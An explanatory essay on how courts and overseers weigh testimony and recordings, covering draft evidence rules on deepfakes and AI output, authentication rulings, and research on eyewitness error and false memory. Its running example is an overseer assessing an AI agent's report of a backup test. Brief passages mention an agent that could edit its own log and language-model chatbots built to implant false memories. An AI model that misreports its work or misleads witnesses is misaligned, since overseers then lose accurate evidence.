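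Perjury law also doesn't cover answers that are true but misleading, so catching them depends on good questioning. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

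Cross-examination lets the opponent test a witness's account. The contractor's lawyer can ask the colleague which window he watched, how far away he sat, whether he went out for food, who pays him and why he told a friend something different in March. The colleague has to answer at once, in front of the jury, without knowing which documents the lawyer has. Cross-examination is better at exposing witnesses who lie or exaggerate than those who are sincerely and confidently wrong.

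The committee thinks none of this can be done to a machine, and Furman notes that this has an odd legal consequence. *Hearsay* is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Since an AI process cannot be cross-examined at all, the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to its output. A note from an absent colleague that reads "the test passed" might therefore be harder to admit as evidence than the same sentence from an agent.

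The agent that ran the restore finished its session months ago. If its developers loaded the transcript into the same model, a lawyer could ask it what happened, but the answer would be a new reading of the disputed record, much like the answer of a colleague who had only read the log. The answer might also change on a second run.

One advantage of machines over human witnesses is that people can test them repeatedly. An engineer can give a program ten thousand cases with known answers and count its errors, whereas the colleague saw one test on one night. The committee would let such validation studies count towards proving that a system is reliable, though it is still concerned that a machine cannot be cross-examined. An average error rate also may not describe how the system performed on the occasion in dispute. In comments printed by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the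 American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that an accurate technology can still fail in a particular case because someone did not calibrate the device or update the software. Cross-examining the person responsible for the device that day is a good way to find out whether this happened.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has been considering since 2023 whether Rule 901 can cope with deepfakes. Its working draft of a new Rule 901(c) has two steps. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item "must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the court will look into it. If that party succeeds, the proponent has to persuade the judge that the item is "more likely than not authentic", or she must exclude it. (The summary in Furman's report at one point puts this second burden on the opponent, but the text of the draft is clear.)

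The first step is meant to stop people from claiming that every video is a deepfake. The second raises the standard and makes the judge herself decide whether the video meets it. A judge who thought a video had a 30% chance of being genuine could admit it under Rule 901(a) but would have to exclude it under the draft. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, argues that the current rule is too weak when a challenge is serious. Even if the opponent has strong evidence that a video is fake, one credible witness for the proponent is enough to get it before the jury.

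The most important passage for anyone hoping to rely on human observers is in the draft's explanatory note. Testimony from a witness with knowledge satisfies Rule 901(a), but the committee says such testimony will not ordinarily be enough once the opponent has shown some likelihood of a deepfake, because a person with knowledge "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake.

*Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in a federal court in Virginia, shows what the committee has in mind. The plaintiff said the voice in a recorded phone call was the defendant's, and the defendant said it was a deepfake. The court held a hearing, listened to someone who knew the defendant's voice, and found that the plaintiff had authenticated the recording. Capra objects in his memo to the committee that deepfakes are a problem because they can fool people who know the voice.

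A likelihood ratio illustrates his objection. Suppose the witness would recognise the voice in a genuine recording with probability 0.95 and in a good clone with probability 0.9. Her recognition then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which would move a judge from even odds to about 51% that the recording is genuine. She knows the voice well, but that barely helps her tell a genuine recording from a clone.

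The note does not distinguish witnesses who recognise a voice from those who took part in the call. A participant can compare the recording with her memory of what was said. Suppose, using made-up figures, that she would confirm a genuine recording with probability 0.95 and an invented one with probability 0.1. Her likelihood ratio is 9.5, so her confirmation would move a judge from even odds to about 90%. She would do much worse if the forger had changed only a date or a price. Even so, the committee's reason for discounting knowledgeable witnesses applies much more strongly to people who recognise a voice or a face than to people who were present at the event.

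Firsthand observation could also matter at the first step. A person framed by a flawless fake may have no technical evidence of forgery, but she can still swear that she was on the call and never said those words. The judge would decide whether that is enough to open an inquiry, but it is at least evidence about the particular recording, unlike a general remark about deepfakes. A liar could swear the same thing, but would risk prosecution.

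The committee deals separately with the liar's dividend. The note points out that judges can already exclude evidence that would mainly confuse the jury. It cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeal court upheld a ruling that barred a defendant from demonstrating how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. Courts also limit what lawyers can tell a jury. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a verdict after the defence lawyer told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

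### Draft Rule 707

Rule 901(c) would cover AI output that someone passes off as something else. Draft Rule 707 covers output that everybody agrees came from an AI, such as a program's opinion that two paintings are by the same artist. If a human expert gave that opinion, Rule 702 would require the proponent to show that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A proponent might avoid that requirement by having a technician run the program and report its answer. The technician would have personal knowledge of what appeared on the screen but might not know whether it was right.

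The revised draft closes this route. It applies when a party offers, without an expert, AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The proponent would have to meet the standards of Rule 702, ordinarily by calling an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The judge could accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances." A certificate under Rule 902(13) would not be enough, because it covers authenticity but not reliability.

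The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has moved towards requiring a human expert to support AI output. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) suggested that when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the proponent could instead show how the system was trained and prove a low error rate with validation studies. The 2026 version says the proponent can do this "through an expert". It also warns that jurors may find AI output harder to discount than the testimony of an expert they have watched under cross-examination, and advises judges to consider telling jurors that machines make errors.

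Draft Rule 707 would apply if an AI agent examined a damaged disk and concluded that a faulty controller had corrupted the backup, because that is the sort of opinion a human expert gives. It would probably not apply to the simplest and most common kind of agent report, that the agent did something and got a certain result. A person who reports that a test passed is saying what he saw, which is ordinary testimony and needs no expert. Rule 602 requires that person to have perceived what he describes, but no rule requires the same of an agent.

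The first version of Rule 707 drew more than 70 written comments, and the committee heard oral testimony in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Some commenters said there was no problem yet. Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender's office in Idaho, replied that police witnesses already present the output of systems they cannot explain, and that trial judges often rule on such evidence without writing an opinion.

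### What people contributed in the cases

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California case, the plaintiffs submitted two videos in which a person called Geri Haas appeared to give a witness's account. The judge compared them with a third exhibit and found that they were deepfakes. The speech was monotone and lacked the usual pauses, and the mouth movements did not match the words. A photograph in the file showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera. The judge dismissed the case to punish the plaintiffs.

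Capra calls this "one of the worst deepfakes ever", so we can infer little from it about how well a judge would detect a good one. The judge remained suspicious of the plaintiffs' other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them. A video of a witness speaking is a record, even if it looks like testimony. Requiring Haas to come to court, take an oath and answer questions would have settled whether the account was hers without anyone studying lip movements.

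In *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on 9 October 2026, the witness who identified the people in a video had not perceived the event it showed. Someone had sent a woman a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The police never found the device that made the recording. The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the video was made. The court held that the woman's detailed identification was sufficient and affirmed his conviction.

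She could not testify that the abuse happened, but she had better personal knowledge of the room and her own body than anyone else. The value of her testimony depends on how many people could have put the same details into a fake. A stranger would have needed pictures of her and of the room, so her testimony greatly reduced the number of people who could have faked the video. The defence lawyer pointed to famous deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video, and the court held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about its authenticity.

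New York's highest court had reached the opposite result on a similar question in February. In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* (Wilson, 2026), a 4–3 majority held that social services had not authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult abusing a child. A state police investigator had visited the house and testified that the living room and some objects he found there matched those in the videos, according to amNY's *Child abuse ruling splits state high court*. The majority answered that most fabricated videos use details of real places and alter only what the forger wants to change, and that deepfakes had therefore made matching details "a more suspect form of authentication".

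The majority is right that the investigator could not authenticate the videos just by having seen the room, because a fake made from footage of that room would match it as well as a genuine video would. The alleged maker had technical skills and had kept the videos in his possession, but he never testified. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* adds that much of what the FBI agent said about the videos' origin was hearsay. In a passage quoted by New York Appellate Digest (2026), the majority said that the agent, the alleged maker or somebody else could have authenticated the videos with adequate testimony. It did not require a witness to the abuse or testimony from the child.

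The dissenters thought the majority had rejected good evidence because of a guess. Judge Madeline Singas cited draft Rule 901(c), under which the mother would first have had to produce some evidence that the video was fake. Judge Shirley Troutman asked how anybody could disprove an unfounded accusation if circumstantial evidence did not count. Both have a point, because the majority had no evidence that this video was false, and its reasoning could apply to nearly any video of a real place. The Iowa court would probably have sided with the dissenters. But the woman in *Amyda* recognised more than a room, so her testimony is harder to explain away than the investigator's.

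In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), the plaintiff disputed recordings of events he had been present for. DeMissie sued a Las Vegas casino after a scuffle with its security staff. He said that someone had used deepfake technology to insert words he never spoke into the police body-camera and casino footage, and he pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. A police systems administrator declared that the department could not add anything to its recordings, and a forensic analyst reported that the casino's files were authentic. The judge watched the footage, saw no sign of alteration and ruled that DeMissie's personal belief was not enough.

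DeMissie had perceived the event and they had not, but he also had an obvious interest in the result. The police and the casino kept separate recordings, so both would have to have been tampered with, and he did not rebut either declaration. The judge's decision seems sound on those facts. But DeMissie had the burden of proof because he was accusing the other side of tampering, and the decision depended on that. It does not settle how a court should treat a firsthand denial when the party offering a recording has to prove it is genuine. An unsupported claim also failed in Canada, in *R. v. Medow* (2025).

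At the 2025 sentencing in *Horcasitas*, an Arizona manslaughter case, the victim's family played an AI-generated video in which the dead man, Christopher Pelkey, appeared to address the man who had killed him. His sister had written the words. Everyone in the room knew that the video was artificial, so deception was not the issue. The judge relied on the video, and in September 2026 an appeal court vacated the sentence, as Brown notes. If Pelkey's sister had told the court what she believed her brother would have felt, the judge could have weighed that as her own attestation. The video instead presented her opinion with his face and voice, although he had attested to nothing.

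### How often courts meet deepfakes

There are few such rulings, despite the attention they have received. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked federal judges whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio item in their court as a deepfake. Of the 931 who replied (45% of those asked), 15 said yes, and ten of those had seen only one such challenge in 2024 and 2025. Among judges who had not seen one, 82% said they would require the challenger to show something first. The most common requirement they named was minimal evidence, such as an affidavit.

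Judges who have faced a deepfake challenge seem less likely to want a new rule. Five of the 15 who had faced one (33%) wanted to amend the rules, compared with 487 of the 889 who had not (55%), according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. However, 15 judges are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

The survey counted challenges, so it would miss a fake that nobody suspected or one that led to a settlement before trial. One judge told the researchers about an informant named Hernandez, who gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government dropped the case without explanation, and the court file contains no decision about whether the evidence was authentic. The facts came out only when Hernandez was sentenced in January 2026. The researchers do not say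 whether he used AI. In that case the false record came from a human source who had presumably vouched for it.

The reported cases are good evidence of how judges reason. Judges want a reason to suspect the particular item, and they accept witnesses who recognise what it shows, although New York's majority was more demanding. But the cases are poor evidence of how often judges are wrong, because in most of them the court never independently learned the truth. Nobody can therefore work out from these cases what share of the recordings that witnesses authenticated were false.

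The committee cited the survey when it decided in May 2026 not to propose Rule 901(c) for now. It also held back the revised Rule 707 and sent both drafts to a meeting with outside experts in October. The meeting was meant to decide whether the rules were necessary and, if so, how to write them, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot AI-generated evidence, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Canadian Judicial Council issued its own guidance in October.

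The drawback of waiting is that the process is slow. Capra calculated that if the committee had approved Rule 901(c) for public comment in spring 2026, it could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, approval in spring 2027 would mean December 2029. Until then, federal judges apply Rule 901(a) to disputed recordings, and testimony from a witness who knows the speaker's voice can be enough to put a recording before a jury.

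## Experiments on what witnesses perceive and remember

Oaths and cross-examination work best against witnesses who lie, but most mistaken witnesses believe what they say. Psychologists have studied these honest mistakes for decades, mainly in cases where someone saw a stranger commit a crime. The US National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) reviewed the research and concluded that an account can go wrong at any stage. During *perception*, poor light, distance or a distraction limits what a witness takes in, and her expectations fill the gaps. During *storage*, the memory fades and changes without her noticing. During *retrieval*, the way someone questions her can affect what she recalls. The remedy depends on the stage. Careful questioning may help the colleague who watched the backup test recall a detail, but it can't recover one he never noticed.

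Wrongful convictions are the best-known evidence that witnesses make serious mistakes. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States* reports that 69% of the first 375 people in the country cleared by DNA testing after conviction had cases involving a mistaken eyewitness identification. In about a third of these misidentification cases, more than one witness had picked the same innocent person. The Innocence Project stopped keeping this national count in 2020. DNA evidence has now contributed to more than 600 exonerations, according to Kothari's *Five Facts About DNA Testing and Wrongful Convictions in 2026* (2026).

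The 69% figure covers only convictions already known to be wrong, so it is not an error rate for witnesses. It also depends on the kind of crime. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) point out in *Convicting with confidence?* that DNA testing is especially useful in sexual assaults by strangers, where the victim's identification is often central to the case. Among 130 people wrongly convicted of murder and later cleared by DNA, 31% had a mistaken identification in their case. Nobody knows how many identifications the police collect each year or how many of them are right.

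### How much a witness's confidence is worth

If the colleague says he is sure the test passed, most psychologists would until recently have told the head of operations to ignore his confidence. In 2001, about 90% of the experts in a survey thought a witness's confidence had little to do with accuracy. Now about 90% think the two are related if the police ask properly, according to the University of Aberdeen's *UK courts 'getting it wrong' on eyewitness evidence*. Wixted and Wells (2017) make much of the case for the new view in a review, *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*. They argue that a witness's confidence is very informative the first time someone tests her memory, provided that the test is clean, or "pristine" in their word.

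A clean lineup meets five conditions. It contains only one suspect, and the others are *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. The suspect does not stand out from the fillers. The officer warns the witness that the offender may not be in the lineup. The officer does not know which person is the suspect, so he can't reveal who it is by a glance or a change of tone. As soon as the witness makes her choice, he asks how sure she is.

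Wixted and Wells combined 15 experiments in which people watched a staged or filmed crime and tried to pick the culprit from a fair lineup. Witnesses who picked the suspect were right 97.1% of the time when they were 90–100% confident and 63.7% of the time when they were 0–20% confident. Such experiments usually include the culprit in half the lineups, so these figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 33 and 1.8. An identification by a very unsure witness is therefore about as strong a piece of evidence as the log that the agent could edit.

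The 97.1% excludes witnesses who picked a filler, because the police would know at once that they were wrong. If 80% of choices from a six-person lineup are right when every wrong choice counts, the conversion that Wixted and Wells used raises the figure to 96%. The colleague's report that the test passed involves no fillers that would expose a bad guess, so Wixted and Wells's other calculation, which counts filler choices as errors, is a better guide to his accuracy. On that measure, confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly, and witnesses who were about 70% sure were right about 70% of the time.

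Accuracy among the most confident witnesses dropped when the lineup was unfair:

| Lineup | Accuracy of the most confident witnesses |
|---|---|
| Fair (average of 15 experiments) | 97% |
| The innocent suspect resembled the culprit more than the fillers did | 88% |
| The innocent suspect was a slightly altered photograph of the culprit | about 70% |
| Only the suspect had the culprit's distinctive feature, such as a black eye | about 66% |
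| Same experiment, with the feature on everyone or covered up | about 86% |

Wixted and Wells could not explain why the fair lineups in the last experiment produced lower accuracy than those in other studies.

Berkowitz and colleagues accept that low confidence at the first test is a warning sign, but object to treating high confidence as close to a guarantee. One reason is that some people are much worse at recognising faces than others, and weak recognisers who said they were 100% confident were right only about 60% of the time. Another is that a real suspect may be much more likely to be innocent than one in an experiment. If only one lineup in ten contained the culprit, a highly confident identification with a likelihood ratio of 33 would be right about 79% of the time.

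They also dispute the history. Wixted and Wells wrote that most witnesses in the DNA cases had been unsure at first, citing work by the law professor Brandon Garrett. Garrett, one of the critics, says his data cannot show this. He obtained trial records for 161 of the cases with a mistaken identification. In 34 of them a witness testified to having been unsure at first, and in 64 a witness had at some point picked somebody else or nobody. But the police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four cases. The rest of the evidence came from what witnesses remembered at trial about their earlier confidence.

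Witnesses' later accounts of how sure they were are poor evidence, because people misremember their confidence. In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about a standard deviation. It also raised their estimates of how confident they had been *before* the remark, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. Witnesses who said the remark had not affected them were affected as much as those who said it had. Preparing for cross-examination also makes witnesses more confident, probably because rehearsing a memory makes it more vivid.

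Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes over a set of photographs before she picked out Ronald Cotton and said, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her, she identified him confidently at trial, and he spent more than ten years in prison for a rape he had not committed. The encouragement changed her memory of her own doubt, and in 2000 she wrote that she had been completely confident when she first saw the photographs.

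The two sides agree on the practical recommendation in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (2021), which Wixted and Wells wrote with Garrett and Elizabeth Loftus, another of the critics and the best-known researcher on false memory. Each test changes the memory it measures, and Wixted told Medical Xpress (2021) that once a memory is contaminated, "there is no way to decontaminate it". For the head of operations, this means that the confidence the colleague expresses on the night is useful evidence, but any he expresses in a meeting three weeks later is of very little use.

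### Looking without seeing

A witness can be present, honest and attentive and still fail to perceive an event. In *Gorillas in Our Midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a short video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked across the scene, and 46% of the 192 viewers did not notice. Viewers following the team in black noticed the black gorilla more often than those following the team in white, which suggests that the second group missed it because it did not resemble what they were looking for. Psychologists call this failure to notice *inattentional blindness*. Because it is a failure of perception, asking the viewers sooner or more skilfully would not have helped.

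Expertise helps observers find what they are looking for, but it only partly protects them from missing what they don't expect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the untrained people who did the same search saw the gorilla, and they were far worse at finding nodules.

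Much the same can happen in technical work. If the colleague is waiting for the word "passed", he may miss a line above it showing that the test skipped the payments table. His report that he saw no errors is then much weaker evidence than his report that he saw "passed". An overseer should ask what he was watching for before treating his silence about something as evidence that it did not happen.

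His eyesight also limits what he can observe. Sharpness of vision falls by half about two degrees (roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length) from the point where a person is looking, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges. Someone reading the bottom of a terminal window can't read the top at the same time. Witnesses also rarely estimate accurately how long they saw a culprit, according to the manual. A reliable clock is therefore better evidence than his estimate of whether the test took forty seconds or four minutes.

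### Words that change a memory

New information can get mixed up with a stored memory. In *source-memory failure*, a person remembers a fact but forgets how she learned it. The manual gives the example of a witness who hears from the police that a suspect has a goatee and later remembers seeing a goatee at the crime. The colleague might read "exit code 0" in the log in the morning and by the afternoon remember having seen it on the screen the night before. If he testified to it, he would be sincere but would only be repeating the log.

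The wording of a question can change what witnesses later report seeing. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 150 students a film of a car accident, then asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. Another 50 were asked the same question with the word "hit", and the remaining 50 were not asked about speed. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 students in the "smashed into" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the third group.

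Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed students slides of a car at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. A later question mentioned one of the two signs in passing. The students were then shown two slides and asked which one they had seen before. When the question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly. When it had mentioned the wrong one, 41% did, which is worse than guessing. This loss of accuracy after misleading information is called the *misinformation effect*.

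Psychologists disagree about which stage a misleading suggestion affects. Loftus's early view was that the new information can alter the stored memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) replied that people may simply report the suggestion because they have forgotten the original detail or trust the questioner. They tested this by leaving the suggested item out of the choices. People who had seen a hammer and then read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench, and they did about as well as people who had not been misled. The suggestion had apparently not erased their memory of the hammer. If McCloskey and Zaragoza are right, good questioning could sometimes recover what the colleague saw. But the head of operations can't tell by listening to him whether his original memory survives, so it is safer to take his account before anyone makes a suggestion.

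Training does not make people immune to misinformation. One experiment studied military personnel at a survival school, whose course included a mock prisoner-of-war camp with isolation and aggressive interrogation. According to the manual, their memories of these events were highly vulnerable to misinformation afterwards. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to protect an engineer's memory, though the study did not test memories of machines.

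Other witnesses are a common source of misinformation. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory Conformity*, showed pairs of people videos of the same event, which they believed were identical. Each video was filmed from a different angle, so some details were visible in only one of them. Of those who discussed the event with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail that only the partner could have seen. Some may have come to remember it, and others may have just believed their partner. Either way, two people who have discussed what they saw no longer count as two independent witnesses. Their agreement can still look persuasive, as in the DNA cases where several witnesses picked the same innocent person, although such agreement can also arise when witnesses all see the same unfair lineup.

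### Doctored photographs and video

People tend to treat a photograph as a check on memory, so a fake one can lead them to remember something that never happened. In *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002) got childhood photographs of 20 adults from their families and edited one for each person to show a hot-air balloon ride that the family confirmed had never happened. By the end of three interviews, half of the participants remembered something about the ride. Because they had had years to forget their real childhood experiences, the result is better evidence about distant memories than about recent ones.

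Later studies used events only days old. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (2012), participants watched a researcher perform simple actions and copied them while a camera recorded the session. The researchers then combined a clip of the participant watching one action with a clip of the researcher performing a different one, filmed after the participant had left. This made it look as if the participant had watched the second action, and therefore copied it too. They placed two such fakes among ten genuine clips in a video just under three minutes long. Many participants came to remember performing actions they had never performed.

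The researchers then told participants which actions were fake. Participants mostly stopped believing that they had performed them, but some still had something like a memory of doing so. So if an overseer shows a colleague a screenshot and learns a week later that it was fabricated, she can correct his belief but may not be able to restore his original memory.

The experiment closest to an oversight dispute is by Wade, Green and Nash (2010), *Can Fabricated Evidence Induce False Eyewitness Testimony?* Sixty people each did a computerised gambling task beside someone who was supposedly another participant. The researchers later falsely claimed that this person had cheated. One group heard only the accusation, a second heard that video evidence existed, and a third watched a doctored video of the cheating. The researchers then asked everyone to sign a witness statement against the accused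 person, but only if they had seen the cheating themselves.

Nearly 40% of those who had watched the video signed at the first request, compared with about 10% of those who had only heard about it and about 5% of those who had heard the accusation alone. These people had all been in the room, and nobody had cheated. Some may have developed a false memory, while others may have inferred that they must have seen something without checking whether they remembered it. A court or an auditor would receive the same signed statement in both cases.

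Something similar could happen in the backup case. A manager shows the colleague a screenshot with a green "restore successful" banner and asks him to confirm in writing that he saw the test pass. If he signs, the file will contain a screenshot and a witness statement that agree, and a reader will give that agreement more weight than it deserves. The manager doesn't have to bribe or threaten him. The groups were small, and accusing someone of cheating is different from confirming that a test passed, so the 40% is not a forecast. But showing an honest person a good fake is an easy way to try to get him to vouch for a false event.

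### AI-edited media and AI interviewers

When Wade and her colleagues did this work, a researcher had to edit each clip by hand. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok, and co-authors, 2024) tested what happens when software does the editing. Two hundred people, in four groups of 50, looked at a set of original images and did an unrelated task. One group then saw the same images again, the second saw versions edited with AI, the third saw AI-generated videos made from the originals, and the fourth saw AI-generated videos made from the edited images. The fourth group reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the first and was 19% more confident in them.

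The change need not be malicious. Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok give the example of a phone that automatically removes bystanders from a photograph and doesn't keep the original. If the photograph showed a crime scene, its owner might later look at it and testify sincerely that nobody else was there. An engineer who photographs a control panel has the same problem if his phone sharpens a blurred digit into the wrong one and he then uses the picture to refresh his memory.

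Questioning by an AI can also create false memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), including Loftus, showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked everyone except a control group 25 questions, five of which contained false suggestions. Some people answered in a survey, some answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and some answered a language-model chatbot that reinforced their wrong answers. Their paper, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, reports that the language-model chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people on 36% of the suggestive questions, and the false memories had not faded a week later.

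*Slip Through the Chat* (2025), by Pataranutaporn and other colleagues, found a similar difference with written material. In the study, 180 people read an article. Some then read an accurate or misleading summary, some discussed the article with an accurate or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them further.

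In both experiments the researchers designed the chatbots to mislead people, so the results do not show that a carefully built AI interviewer would do worse than a manager with a theory about what went wrong. It might do better, since it can ask the same neutral questions every time. The results are still a reason to keep the agent whose work is in dispute away from the witness. If the colleague asks the agent what happened with last night's test and it tells him the run succeeded, his later account will come partly from the agent.

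Written accounts can create false memories as effectively as fabricated images do. In *Face/Off*, Murphy and colleagues (2023) showed 436 people deepfake clips from film remakes that do not exist, such as *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. On average, 49% of participants falsely remembered a given remake, but short written descriptions misled them just as well as the deepfakes. Garry and Wade (2005) similarly found that written stories about a childhood balloon ride produced more false memories than doctored photographs did.

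This seems to conflict with the gambling experiment, in which seeing the video had a much larger effect than hearing about it. One explanation is that participants who only heard about the video were told just that it existed, whereas a written story supplies details the reader can imagine. The studies also measured different things, and a false memory of news about a film is easier to create than a false memory of what one saw in a room. Plain text can still be enough to create false memories, and the colleague is more likely to read an agent's fluent summary than to see a deepfake of himself.

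### Taking a witness's account

The colleague should therefore write down what he saw as soon as he can. People forget fastest at the start. In Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century experiments on nonsense syllables, about two-thirds of the material was gone after a day. People remember meaningful events much better, but a delay also gives them more chances to pick up information from elsewhere.

A witness should write his statement before he sees the log, the agent's report or any footage. Many companies instead gather everyone in a meeting after an incident, put the log on a screen and build a timeline together. This is a sensible way to find the fault and get the system running, but the log then shapes everyone's account, and the company has no independent witnesses. Writing a statement first takes ten minutes, and the meeting can still go ahead. If the witness remembers more after seeing the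 log, he can add it in a second statement and explain what prompted the memory. The first statement should stay unchanged even if it contains mistakes, because correcting it to match the log would remove the disagreements an overseer most needs to know about.

Each witness should write their account alone. The National Research Council recommends that police limit contact between witnesses and ask open questions that don't suggest an answer. "What did you see on the screen?" is better than "Did you see the test pass?" Ideally, the person asking should not know what the log contains. In an experiment that Wixted and Wells describe, some lineup administrators believed they knew which person was guilty. Witnesses who picked that person were more confident, even though the administrators read from a script. In a small company, everyone may know what the log contains, but a written form with fixed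 questions removes much of the problem.

The statement should separate what the witness saw from what he concluded, and say how sure he is of each fact, in his own words or as a percentage. The questioner should not react. The witness might say, "I watched the test window from my desk at about 11:40. The word 'passed' appeared at the bottom. I did not scroll up. I'm about 70% sure that it was the orders test and not the customers test." This is less impressive than "I confirm that the test passed", but it gives the overseer much more to check and would be hard to turn into a claim about the whole backup later.

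The National Research Council also recommends that police film the identification. The film helps show whether the questioner prompted the witness, though someone could alter this record too. A second person who was in the room can say whether the film matches what happened.

None of this recovers what the witness failed to perceive. To reduce such gaps, the overseer has to tell the witness before the event what to look at and ask a second observer to watch something else, because two people looking at the word "passed" are likely to miss the same warning.

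### From strangers' faces to a stopped machine

None of the experiments described here asked engineers to report what they had seen a machine do. The National Research Council warns that even findings about eyewitnesses often transfer poorly from the laboratory to police work, so the percentages should not be applied to engineers.

Recognising a stranger after one brief look is unusually hard. The National Academies' manual contrasts it with recognising familiar objects, such as one's own coffee mug, which people do very well. An engineer who works beside a robot arm every day will not confuse it with another arm the way a robbery victim confuses two bearded men. Difficulties with faces of another race, unfair lineups and chance resemblance have no close equivalent for the engineer. On these grounds, an engineer's report that the arm stopped should be considerably more reliable than a witness's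 identification of a stranger.

But familiarity also causes errors, because people fill gaps in what they perceive with what usually happens, and do so again when they recall it. The manual describes witnesses who add a gun to their memory of a robbery because robberies often involve guns. An engineer who has seen the arm stop a hundred times after someone pressed the red button may remember seeing the button pressed the one time the arm stopped by itself. He is probably right that it stopped, but he is less reliable on how long it took, what happened just before and whether the warning light was already on, unless he had a reason to notice. He also couldn't see why it stopped, because the cause was in software.

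The findings on suggestion, shared accounts and false records probably transfer best, because these effects depend on how people keep track of where they learned something, not on faces. A false log about the arm would affect an engineer who reads it just as a false news report affects a witness.

Someone who finds a machine stopped has one advantage over most witnesses to crimes. A robbery is over in a minute, but a stopped machine usually stays stopped until somebody restarts it. The observer can go closer, try the controls, call someone over and write down the position of the machine's arm while looking at it. The note then depends very little on memory. It still depends on perception, but the observer can look again.

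## Experiments on telling genuine media from synthetic media

An engineer who isn't sure whether a machine has stopped can go and look at it again, but a manager who has only a photograph of the machine can't learn more about it by looking at the photograph again. She perceives only the file firsthand, not the event it appears to show, so her skill at spotting fakes is separate from her reliability as a witness. Someone with an excellent memory for what happened in front of her may be bad at recognising generated images.

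The overseer in the backup example has to judge whether a screenshot is genuine whenever the agent or a contractor sends her one. Researchers have tested how well people make this judgment about photographs, voices and video, and people mostly do poorly.

### Photographs of damage

*Can You Trust What You See?*, by Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, uses pictures of objects and documents, which are closer to an overseer's evidence than the faces in most earlier studies. Its dataset, *SLED-1400*, contains 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small civil disputes, such as dented cars, broken electronics, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from the description. The researchers kept all 1,200 synthetic pictures, including the poor ones.

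A group of 136 people with no forensic training then viewed 20 pictures each. Half the pictures were real, and participants knew that some might not be. Leaving out the 5% of answers that were "unsure", people were right 64.8% of the time. Four AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged the whole set.

| Source of the picture | People who judged it correctly | AI models, average |
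|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 64% | 100% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 98% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 15% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 20% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

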